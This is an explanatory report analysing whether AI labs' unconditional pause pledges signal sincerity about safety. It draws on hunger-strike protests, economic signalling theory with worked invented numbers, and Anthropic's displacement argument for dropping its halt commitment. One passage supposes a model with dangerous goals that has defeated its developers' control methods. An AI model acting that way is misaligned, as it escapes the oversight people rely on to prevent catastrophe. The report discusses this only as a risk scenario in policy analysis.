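# Unconditional pause pledges as signals of an AI lab's sincerity about safety

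## What is an unconditional pause pledge, and why would it say anything about a lab?

An unconditional pause pledge is a promise by an AI company to stop developing its most capable systems, whatever its rivals do. Researchers call such systems frontier models and the companies that build them frontier labs. Critics who ask a lab for this promise usually hope that a pause would lower the danger and that the lab's answer would show whether it means what it says about safety.

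The second hope exists because people who run these labs have described AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 letter that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a statement to the same effect, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Both companies kept building AI. Labs usually defend this by arguing that somebody will build the technology anyway and that careful developers should get there first. The argument may well be right, but a company that cared only about revenue could make it too, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether a lab is sincere.

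### Two hunger strikes, two demands

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. His statement, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, called on the company's management, directors and employees to stop "their reckless actions" immediately and do everything in their power to end the race towards more powerful AI. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic should stop endangering lives through AI development and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei should explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives. He told Futurism, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." He did not make his demand that Anthropic stop conditional on what OpenAI or anyone else did.

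Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who now makes films and interviews on the subject, began a second hunger strike on 5 September, outside DeepMind's offices in London. Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, reposted his statement. It repeats much of Reichstadter's language, then asks only that Hassabis publicly state that DeepMind will halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". An open letter to Hassabis specified companies in the West and China. Trazzi told Waite that a lot of people had misread the demand as a call to stop tomorrow. The Standard reported Trazzi's condition correctly but also attributed it to Reichstadter, who had set no such condition.

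The two men also wanted different things. Trazzi told Waite that he had looked for a request Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks, and he told Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) that if enough leaders made the statement, global coordination around a pause would follow. His request was more a plan for starting a joint pause than a test of anyone's honesty. Denys Sheremet, who joined Trazzi on the third day, came closer to treating it as a test. He argued that Hassabis has said everyone might die because of this technology, and that a person who says that should act accordingly.

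Business Insider got no immediate response from Anthropic or DeepMind. About two weeks into Reichstadter's fast, the Standard reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded, although he had left a letter for Amodei with the lobby's security guard on the first day. Trazzi stopped his fast after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. He posted that a close colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing, and he replied "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

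### Sorting the pledges

It is easy to be confused about what the two men wanted, because pause pledges differ in two ways that people tend to conflate. The stop can begin immediately or when some stated danger appears, and it may or may not depend on what rivals do.

| | Whatever rivals do (unconditional) | Only if the other leading developers stop too (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| **No danger needs to appear first** | Reichstadter's demand: Anthropic stops now | Trazzi's demand: DeepMind stops once all the other major companies agree to |
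| **Stop when a stated danger appears** | A lab promises to halt if a model fails a set safety test, even if its rivals carry on | A lab promises to halt at that point, provided that its rivals halt as well |

In this report, a pause pledge is unconditional if it doesn't depend on what rival labs do. Some writers use the word to mean "immediate", so they would call a promise to stop at a danger threshold conditional. By this report's definition, a lab makes an unconditional pledge if it promises to halt when its model can help a novice build a bioweapon, even if every competitor continues. Anthropic's published safety policy contained a commitment close to this one until the company dropped it in early 2026.

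Small differences in wording matter a lot within each cell. Trazzi's statement refers to halting the *development* of frontier models, but in Business Insider's report he asks Hassabis not to *release* any more of them. A lab could keep a promise about releases while training ever larger models for its own use. And a lab that promises to stop if "all" the others do has no obligation to stop if even one company anywhere refuses.

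### Sincere and insincere labs

In this report, a lab is sincere if it would give up substantial profit and position to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insincere lab says the same things but would not make that sacrifice.

The definition concerns what a company would do, and its executives' private feelings do not settle that. A chief executive can worry deeply about human extinction and still run an insincere lab. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has applied signalling theory to AI companies, makes this point about published ethics principles in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023). She observes that the people who write such a document may honestly intend every line of it, but outsiders may still learn nothing from it about how the company will behave, because the company responds to its investors and its market.

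A lab's sincerity can also change over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, describes the "type shift problem". Standard signalling models assume that each sender has a fixed "type", a set of characteristics that others cannot observe, but governments change their staff, and the staff change their aims. The same worry applies to companies, which take on new investors and replace their chief executives. An outsider who correctly judges a lab to be sincere one year therefore cannot assume that it will be sincere the next.

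Several groups want to judge whether a lab is sincere about safety. Staff are the clearest case, since they choose which company to work for. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it on to senior policy staff. They had not acted on it by the time Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, which senior managers had insisted Google would not do. The employee learned what kind of company it was by staying and watching, which was slow and difficult. Staff also have some leverage once they know. One commenter on Reichstadter's statement thought Anthropic was a better target than OpenAI because so many of its employees care about safety and would argue about a hunger striker at the door.

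Regulators face a version of the same problem. Rosenstock notes that AI developers almost always know more about their systems than the people trying to interpret their statements, so a regulator has to decide how far to rely on a company's own account. Donors who fund safety research want to know which labs will use it. The public is being asked to accept a risk based on developers' good intentions.

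A lab benefits from seeming sincere about safety, because outsiders are then more willing to work for it, buy from it, invest in it and defend it in a legislature. An insincere lab wants these benefits just as much, so it has a strong reason to imitate a sincere one. Rosenstock asks whether anyone can distinguish an agent who honestly reports its ethical commitments from one who merely says what customers and regulators like to hear. Her short answer is no, because nobody can detect intentions directly. But outsiders can look for acts that one kind of agent would find harder to perform than the other.

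### Spence's job market

The standard account of such acts comes from the economist Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper on the prize, names the three as founders of the theory of markets in which one side has information that the other needs and cannot check.

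*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who would pay more for able workers but cannot tell at the interview who is able. It also assumes that education does not make anyone more productive. Nobody thinks this is quite true, but the lecture notes *Signaling* identify it as the assumption that distinguishes the model from theories in which school raises productivity. Under that assumption, would anyone still pay for a degree, and would employers be right to care about it?

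An example with invented numbers shows how the answer can be yes. An able worker produces 100 for the firm and a less able one 60, and there are equally many of each. If employers can't tell them apart, competition leads them to pay everyone the average, 80. Suppose there is also a degree that costs an able worker 25 in fees, time and effort, and costs a less able worker 50 because they find the coursework harder. Employers offer 100 to people with the degree and 60 to people without it. An able worker takes the degree, because 100 − 25 = 75 is more than 60. A less able worker doesn't, because 100 − 50 = 50 is less than 60. Employers then find that graduates produce 100 and the others 60, so they have no reason to change their offers.

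This is a *separating outcome*, in which the two types act differently and so reveal which type they are. It works because the wage premium of 40 lies between the two types' costs of getting a degree. The able workers net 75, less than the 80 they would earn if degrees did not exist. Yet none of them can gain by skipping the degree, since employers would then take them for the other type and pay them 60.

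If the degree were replaced with an easy online certificate that cost either kind of worker 10, everybody would take it at first to get the wage of 100. Employers would then discover that certificate holders produce 80 on average and cut the wage to 80. Workers would still buy the certificate, because it would leave them with 80 − 10 = 70, while employers would assume that anyone without one is less able and pay them 60. This is a *pooling outcome*, in which both types act alike, so employers learn nothing from the act. Workers can also pool by all refusing. If the degree cost an able worker 45 and a less able one 90, neither would take it, and employers would again pay everybody 80.

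In economics, a *costly signal* is an act that is informative because one type of sender is more willing to bear its cost than another. A high cost is not enough, because a signal that is equally hard for everyone to send doesn't distinguish between them. The encyclopedia article *Signalling (economics)* gives Spence's critical assumption as a negative correlation between the cost of the signal and the productivity of the worker, so the signal must cost less for more productive workers. Reichstadter's fast is a fair example of a costly signal, since few people who did not believe in the emergency would go two weeks without food. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a critic of the protest granted that a hunger strike is "an extreme, costly signal", but thought this one was closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate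 protest. The critic also ruled out that it would force Anthropic to act and doubted that it would reach many people who were not already sympathetic.

Spence confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, a limit that fits AI labs badly. A frontier lab makes promises year after year to much the same audience, which can also judge the lab by its record of keeping them.

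### From workers to labs

To carry the model over, put labs in the place of workers and outsiders in the place of the employer. The reward is the *benefit of being believed*, B, meaning what a lab gains in staff, customers, investment and political goodwill if outsiders think it sincere. The price is the *cost of stopping*, C, meaning what the lab loses, by its own values, if it actually stops. Write B_S and C_S for a sincere lab and B_I and C_I for an insincere one. If labs keep the pledges they sign, an unconditional pause pledge separates them when

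B_S > C_S and B_I < C_I.

These figures are also invented. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either lab, so B_S = B_I = 10, and stopping takes away revenue and position worth 25. An insincere lab has nothing to set against that loss, so C_I = 25. A sincere lab loses the same 25 but values the lower risk of a catastrophe at 21, so C_S = 25 − 21 = 4. The sincere lab has a net gain of 6 if it signs and stops. The insincere lab would have a net loss of 15, so it refuses. An outsider can therefore tell which lab is sincere from how each responds to the demand.

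This is roughly the reasoning behind the challenge to "prove it". It depends heavily on labs keeping the pledges they sign. Suppose instead that a lab can sign, enjoy the goodwill, and keep building when the time comes to pause, with no consequences. The pledge is then *cheap talk*, a statement the speaker can make or break without penalty. The insincere lab now gains 10 from signing and loses nothing, so both labs sign and the outsider faces a pooling outcome.

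Cheap talk can be believable when neither side gains by lying. Two friends who want to meet, for example, can believe each other about which café they are heading for. Spence (2001) observed in his Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, that signals are not very complicated when both parties want the information to get across accurately, but that in markets with hidden differences in quality their incentives usually don't align. The incentives don't align here either, because an insincere lab does better if outsiders mistake it for a sincere one.

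### Four ways to put a price on a promise

The remedy is to make the promise costly. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to do this for AI. It draws on research into how states convince one another that they mean what they say. The four categories come from the political scientist Kai Quek, who classified signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes that earlier work had covered only two of the four combinations, sunk costs and tied hands.

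| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on keeping the promise? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI systems |
| Installment costs | Later, once or in a series of payments | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
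| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investments in models whose workings people can more easily interpret |

Most real signals combine several of these kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining it for decades is an installment cost, and the ally has to judge whether the payments will continue.

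CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a lab that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it later keeps its promises. A pledge to pause, taken as a bare promise, is an attempt to tie hands, and the lab loses nothing unless it breaks the pledge. An actual pause is an installment cost, because the lab loses revenue and competitive position each month that the pause lasts. An outsider who treats a pledge as if it were a pause credits the lab with losses it has not taken.

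How much a pledge reveals about a lab depends on the penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest work through a parallel case, in which the United States promises not to use overwhelming AI power to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the power, so a public promise reassures rivals only if even an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it expects to gain. On the invented numbers for labs, an insincere lab facing a penalty below 10 would sign, gain 10 in goodwill, and break the pledge when the time came to pause, because it would lose less than it had gained. If the penalty were between 10 and 25, that lab would still lose less by breaking the pledge than by keeping it, but it would do better not to sign at all. A penalty in that range is enough for outsiders who only want to tell the labs apart,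 but those who want development to stop need one above 25.

Quek tested how audiences respond to the four kinds of cost in controlled experiments that varied the size of the cost. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a signal with a small cost was no more credible than one with no cost, while a large cost raised credibility sharply. For reducible costs, credibility rose at each step from no cost to a small cost to a large one. The experiments concern promises and threats between states, and they measured whether people believed a signal, not whether those people were right about the sender. Still, if outsiders judge labs in the same way, a lab gains little credibility by attaching a token penalty to a pause pledge.

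CSET warns that companies may think about the consequences of breaking a public promise differently from governments. Voters may punish a democratic government for it at the next election, but a company answers to its shareholders, who may approve of the decision.

### Cost and fakeability

Rosenstock suggests also asking, about the same acts, how hard a signal is to send when the thing it stands for is absent. She gives two examples from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator often leaps high into the air, which only an agile animal can do, so the display is nearly impossible to fake. Poisonous frogs signal their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours and get the same protection. The more of these mimics there are, the less reason a predator has to avoid brightly coloured frogs.

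Rosenstock treats the sacrifice a signal requires and the difficulty of faking it as two ways of describing the same function. The gazelle's leap uses energy, but the animal needs that agility for escaping anyway, so it seems more natural to say that a slow gazelle cannot fake the leap than that it cannot spare the energy. She and Cailin O'Connor modelled players who meet repeatedly, can cheat one another, and can apologise afterwards. Cooperation could survive insincere apologies if apologising required a substantial sacrifice or if apologies were hard to fake, and the two were interchangeable. It also required the same players to keep meeting, and some of them to be willing to accept an apology at the risk of being cheated again.

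The second lens is useful because it draws attention to things a lab does anyway. A written pledge is close to the frog's colouring, since any company can produce one. Letting outside auditors examine safety work is harder to fake for a lab that has done none. Rosenstock therefore doubts that the best approach is to demand commitments and then try to make them credible, because everyone wants credit for making a commitment without having to follow through. She would have outsiders look at anything visible that a company does or declines to do, including whether it agrees to independent audits. She also expects signals to become less informative once people reward them, because those without good intentions then have a motive to produce the same signals. If a pause pledge became the accepted mark of a responsible lab, some labs would sign one for that reason alone.

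She adds, consistent with Spence's model, that the loss from sending a fakeable signal can make the signal work only if that loss is not too large for honest senders. In the invented case, the sincere lab would lose 25 by stopping but valued the safety gained at 21, so its net loss was only 4. If it expected its rivals to carry on and the danger to remain about as great, it would lose most of that safety benefit. Its net loss would then rise towards 25, and it would refuse the pledge, as the insincere lab does.

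## Would a sincere lab have good reason to refuse?

A sincere lab would have good reason to refuse an unconditional pause pledge if it expected that stopping while its rivals continued would do little for safety, or even make a catastrophe more likely. The worry is *displacement*, in which less careful rivals take the place of the lab that stops. Anthropic gave the fullest official version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its own commitment to halt regardless of what its rivals did.

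### The displacement argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others trained and released systems without strong ones, the world could become more dangerous. The least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change in version 3.0.

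Each part of the argument has a plausible mechanism. Much safety research consists of studying the newest models, which takes a great deal of computing power. A lab that paused would eventually have only outdated models to study and less revenue to pay for the work. It would probably lose influence too, because other companies have less reason to copy a lab that has stopped competing. In its post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that the same principles helped inform early AI laws.

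A stop could also last much longer than anyone intended. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Anthropic, says that protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. A lab that had promised to halt until it could meet that standard might be unable to resume without such help.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", a remark quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. He also doubted that unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns and suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators got involved.

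### When would stopping alone lower the risk?

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the argument needs. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if the lab continues. If it stops and nobody follows, displacement raises the risk to 11%. If its stop sets off a general slowdown, the risk falls to 5%. Let p be the chance that a general slowdown follows. The expected risk from stopping, in per cent, is

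5p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 6p.

The expected risk is below 10% when p is greater than 1/6, or about 17%. If stopping alone would instead raise the risk to 13%, the expected risk is (13 − 8p)%, and p must be greater than 37.5% to bring it below 10%.

More generally, let d be the rise in risk if the lab stops alone and g the fall in risk if everyone slows down. Stopping is safer than continuing when

p > d / (d + g).

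| Rise in risk if the lab stops alone (d) | Chance needed if a general slowdown cuts risk from 10% to 5% | Chance needed if it cuts risk only to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything above zero | Anything above zero |
| 0.5 points | 9% | 20% |
| 1 point | 17% | 33% |
| 3 points | 37.5% | 60% |

The starting level of risk does not appear in the formula. Risks of 40%, 41% and 35% give the same bar as 10%, 11% and 5%. Two labs can therefore agree about stopping alone while disagreeing widely about how dangerous AI is, and the reverse is also possible. Outside DeepMind, Sheremet said that someone who says everyone might die should act accordingly. That seems right, but a lab can't infer from the size of the danger which action would reduce it.

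The formula also shows how Kaplan's remark differs from the policy's argument. If stopping would help nobody but also do no harm, d is zero, and even a tiny chance of a general slowdown makes stopping the safer choice. To refuse purely on safety grounds, a lab needs the stronger claim that stopping alone would make things worse, and Anthropic's policy says that it "could" do so.

The two sides disagree mainly about p, almost as much about d, and less about g. *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. If g is 5 points, a lab that puts p at 2% should stop only if displacement would add less than about 0.1 points of risk, while a lab that puts p at 50% should stop even if displacement would add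 4. People have very little past experience from which to estimate p, so they can easily hold either view.

So far the calculation has ignored the lab's other losses. In the running example, stopping takes away 25 in revenue and position, being believed is worth 10, and the sincere lab values the lower risk at 21. Suppose the 21 is for the full five-point fall, or 4.2 per point. If the lab is certain that everyone will slow down, its net loss from stopping is 25 − 21 = 4, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed, so it signs. If it puts the chance at 50%, it expects stopping to reduce the risk by only 2 points, worth 8.4. Its net loss is then 16.6, which is more than 10, so it refuses. It signs only if it puts the chance at about 76% or higher. A lab that cared more about each point of risk would sign at a lower chance, but never below 1 in 6.

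If a sincere lab thinks that nobody will follow, stopping adds a point of risk, and the lab would lose 25 + 4.2 = 29.2 by stopping, more than the 25 an insincere lab would lose.

### Would anyone follow?

Supporters of a unilateral halt reply that the displacement argument ignores how the halt would affect other labs and governments. Under one proposal from June 2026, Anthropic would stop work on more capable models for about three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify that it had stopped, and ask the other labs to join. Supporters expect this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since the chief executives of both have said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". They also think governments might take the danger more seriously, and point to Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to hold back its Mythos model from general release.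 The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute.

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a short story from April 2026, imagines how this pressure might build. It is written as a news report, but its events and its quotations about the pause are invented. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models with no date for resuming, but keeps selling its existing ones. AI-related public companies lose more than $800 billion in value within 48 hours. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, China's foreign ministry expresses "deep concern", and a bill in the US Congress for a moratorium on new data centres gains eight cosponsors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praises Anthropic and invites its staff to work for him. Google DeepMind says it is taking the matter seriously,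 but no other lab stops.

So even a sympathetic piece of fiction doesn't reach a general slowdown, at least in its first two days. In the discussion that followed, the author claimed only that a halt would have some large effects. The author put the chance of adequate legislation below half, even with significant global efforts to pass it. That chance could still be enough to justify stopping, but it has to be multiplied by the chance that those efforts happen. If both chances were 40%, for example, the result would be 16%, just short of the 1 in 6 bar.

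One commenter on the fictional report thought the halt was unrealistic and would be unpersuasive. In the story, Anthropic's official explanation is a single sentence saying that its safety techniques are not yet adequate. The commenter argued that the real company has always wanted compelling evidence, so it would stop only if something specific had scared it, and it would expect the same thing to scare other experts. On this view, a halt makes the world safer by convincing other people that there is something to fear, which a display of moral seriousness won't do. The commenter gave the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". The board did not publish convincing evidence, and Altman was back within days.

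A halt backed by better evidence might go differently. Suppose Anthropic's researchers showed that a model was close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, that it had dangerous goals, and that their methods of controlling it had failed. Government and independent testers could check the findings, and the company could then present them to its rivals and to legislators. Rivals would then have a reason to stop whatever they thought of Anthropic, though a general slowdown would still be far from certain.

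Such evidence may be hard to get. Anthropic says that its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A lab that had pledged to stop at a danger threshold might therefore decide that it had probably crossed the threshold, stop, and have no evidence that would persuade anyone else to do the same.

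Rivals and governments might also be persuaded and still carry on. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the leading powers do not trust one another enough to stop or to allow inspections, that each has a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a large country. Antitrust law might also prevent labs from coordinating a pause, as Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A rival that independently decided to follow Anthropic would presumably face less legal risk than one that negotiated a joint halt, but without negotiation it would be harder for each lab to know that the others will stop.

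### How much would a halt cost?

Supporters of a three-month halt think it would cause little displacement. They concede that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might not join, but doubt that these companies could catch up much in so short a time. If a short halt raised the risk by only 0.2 points and a general slowdown would still cut it by 5, a 4% chance of triggering a slowdown would be enough to offset the added risk.

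This assumes that a three-month halt can lead to a much longer slowdown. If it led everyone to pause for only three months, the benefit would be smaller too. If that pause cut the risk by 1 point, the lab would again need a chance of 0.2 / 1.2, or 1 in 6. The case for a short halt therefore depends heavily on what governments and rivals would do with the time.

Anthropic accepts part of the argument about leads. Under an appendix to its scaling policy, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense if displacement is the main worry, because a lab with a long lead can stop for a while without being overtaken. But the commitment ends when rivals catch up, which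 is when an unconditional pledge would require the most of a lab. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances if it thinks this appropriate. Its argument is against promising in advance to stop, so it could still stop one day without contradicting itself.

The commercial cost is harder to judge. Supporters of a halt note that Anthropic's refusal to accept the US military's terms for using its models seems to have helped the company more than it hurt. A sceptic replied that this was relatively easy to predict, but that it is much harder to see how a company could stop improving its models without losing revenue. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the early training of its next model in November 2026, and that its shares rose on the news. That is mildly encouraging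 for short delays, but investors could reasonably react very differently to a halt with no end date.

An indefinite halt would also threaten the safety research it was meant to allow time for. One critic of the fictional halt expected Anthropic's safety research to more or less collapse once the company could no longer afford the computing power, and saw no assurance that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would spend more on theirs. The story's author replied that studying existing models should cost much less than training new ones, but guessed that the company would have six to twelve months at most. A government, a philanthropist or someone else could pay for the research. Otherwise, both the critic and the author seem to expect it to run out of money during a long halt.

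### Does it matter who is in front?

Some supporters of a halt reject displacement altogether, with an argument about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. They argue that if alignment is easy enough for a sufficiently capable AI to solve, whoever leads will solve it, because even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own system. If alignment is so hard that no current developer can solve it in time, it makes no difference whether Anthropic or a rival builds the system that goes wrong. In either case, a lab doesn't make the world more dangerous by giving up its lead.

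This leaves out the cases in between, where alignment is hard enough that a careless developer would fail but a careful one would succeed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that people's opinion of the company depends largely on whether they believe alignment falls in this range. In his view, Anthropic looks very good if the problems are hard but its approach can solve them. If they are well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone."

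A lab that is unsure how hard alignment is can average over the possibilities. Suppose it gives equal chances to alignment being easy, being very hard, and falling in between, and thinks displacement would add 3 points of risk in the middle case and nothing in the others. On average displacement adds 1 point, which gives the original bar of 1 in 6. If the lab gives the middle case only a 10% chance, displacement adds 0.3 points on average and the bar drops to about 6%. So the decision to stop depends directly on the lab's view of how hard alignment is, a technical question on which researchers disagree a great deal.

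The argument also covers only the risk of losing control of an AI system. Someone could use a perfectly obedient model to build a biological weapon if its developer had weak safeguards against misuse. For that kind of risk, it matters which developer has the most capable models, however hard alignment turns out to be.

### Stopping now or stopping later

A lab can also probably halt unilaterally only once. By the time it resumed, it would have lost staff and market share, and a second announcement would put much less pressure on anyone. A sincere lab might therefore want to save its halt for when others would be more likely to follow.

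Suppose the chance of a general slowdown is 10% now but would be 40% after researchers found clear evidence of danger. With the original numbers, stopping now gives an expected risk of 11 − 0.6 = 10.4%, which is worse than continuing. Stopping later gives 11 − 2.4 = 8.6%, if the extra risk in the meantime is negligible. On these numbers, a lab should refuse to stop now even if it fully intends to stop later.

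The argument for waiting depends heavily on the proviso. A lab that waits keeps building more capable systems, and the clear evidence might arrive too late or be the catastrophe itself. A lab can also keep saying indefinitely that the right moment hasn't come. The argument is therefore much stronger if the lab can say roughly what evidence would make it stop.

### Two sincere labs can give different answers

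Two labs that care equally about safety can make different decisions about the pledge if they disagree only about how other people would react. In this example, both labs lose 25 by stopping, gain 10 from being believed, and count each point of risk as a loss of 4.2. The first lab puts the chance of a general slowdown at 80% and expects stopping to reduce the risk by 3.8 points. That brings its loss from stopping down to about 9, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed, so it signs. The second lab puts the chance at 10% and expects stopping to increase the risk by 0.4 points. That brings its loss up to about 27, so it refuses.

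An estimate of 80% looks too optimistic given the obstacles to a general slowdown, and a less optimistic sincere lab would have to care much more about risk before it signed. Most sincere labs would therefore probably refuse, unless they place a very high value on safety or expect a halt to come with unusually persuasive evidence.

An insincere lab can give the same explanation as the lab that refused, and it loses nothing by doing so. Futurism grants that Anthropic's reasoning has perhaps "a kernel of truth" but calls it a spurious justification for dropping the commitment. Both could be true, since a company can make a correct argument and still have other motives.

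If Anthropic determines that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, its policy requires it to discuss that comparison, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to encourage regulation in its risk report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report if the comparison plays a major role. This gives outsiders some reasoning to check, although Anthropic decides whether the risk is high enough for the requirement to apply.

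## What does a refusal, or an acceptance, tell an outsider?

How much an outsider can learn from a lab's answer depends on how differently sincere and insincere labs would answer. If most sincere labs would turn down an unconditional pause pledge, as seems likely, a refusal is weak evidence that a lab is insincere. An acceptance is usually much stronger evidence that the lab is sincere, although in some circumstances it should make outsiders trust the lab less.

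### The signing game

Suppose again that labs keep the pledges they sign. Outsiders see only whether a lab signs or refuses, and decide how far to trust it. Let B be what a lab gains when outsiders go from being certain it is insincere to being certain it is sincere. If outsiders treat a signature as proof of sincerity and a refusal as proof of insincerity, a lab signs if B is at least C.

In the earlier example, both labs benefited equally from being believed, but an insincere lab may well gain more, since it cares more about the extra customers and investment. Patell and Guest find a similar problem among states. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, because it keeps the chance to dominate them later. It is therefore willing to make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained government would make.

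Suppose B_S = 4 and B_I = 6. Either lab would lose 12 in revenue and position by stopping. The sincere lab expects that stopping would slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and it values that reduction at 2, so C_S = 10 and C_I = 12. Neither lab signs, because 4 is less than 10 and 6 is less than 12. If the sincere lab came to think that stopping would reduce the risk a lot, and valued that reduction at 9, C_S would fall to 3. The sincere lab would then sign, while the insincere lab would still refuse.

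There are four possible combinations of costs and benefits.

| | The insincere lab would lose by signing (B_I < C_I) | The insincere lab would gain or break even (B_I ≥ C_I) |
|---|---|---|
| **The sincere lab would lose by signing (B_S < C_S)** | Both refuse, and outsiders learn nothing | Only an insincere lab would want to sign, so a signature would give it away and both refuse |
| **The sincere lab would gain or break even (B_S ≥ C_S)** | Only the sincere lab signs, so the answer reveals the type | Both want to sign, so a signature proves little |

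A signature can be weak evidence of sincerity even when both labs want to sign. If both always signed, outsiders would still put the chance that a signer is sincere at 50%, and a signature would be worth only half of B. An insincere lab whose cost of stopping is between half of B and B would therefore sign only some of the time. For example, if stopping cost the insincere lab 4.5 and the sincere lab always signed, the insincere lab would sign a third of the time, and a signature would raise outsiders' estimate to 75%.

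Critics who mainly want development to stop might be happy for both labs to sign. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies states that deliberately make backing down worse for themselves. If they make it bad enough, even a state that would otherwise have given way prefers to fight, so the commitment creates resolve without showing how much the state had before. A binding pause pledge could likewise make an insincere lab stop without showing anyone that it was insincere.

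### The same costs can give two results

The result also depends on what people expect. Suppose C_S is still 3, but nobody expects any lab to sign. Outsiders who see a lab refuse then still think it 50% likely to be sincere. If a lab's benefit is proportional to that estimate, a sincere lab that refuses gets half of B_S, or 2. It would get at most 4 − 3 = 1 by signing, so it refuses. The insincere lab also refuses, so the expectation that nobody will sign is correct.

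In signaling games, the same costs and benefits can lead to more than one outcome. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) describes a version of Spence's job market in which the same costs allow both a separating outcome, where different types of worker act differently, and a pooling one, where they all act the same way. An outsider therefore can't work out what a refusal means from the costs and benefits alone.

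A lab that people already trust therefore has the least reason to sign. If outsiders think it is 90% likely to be sincere, signing can add at most a tenth of B_S, or 0.4, while a lab with a doubtful reputation can gain much more.

### How far should an outsider's estimate move?

Since labs of the same type can disagree about their rivals, it is more realistic to ask how often each type would refuse.

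Suppose there are 100 sincere labs and 100 insincere ones, so an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that any given lab is sincere. If 95 of the sincere labs and 99 of the insincere ones refuse the pledge, a lab that refuses is 95/194, or 49%, likely to be sincere, only one percentage point lower than before. Five of the six labs that sign are sincere, so an acceptance would raise the estimate to 83%.

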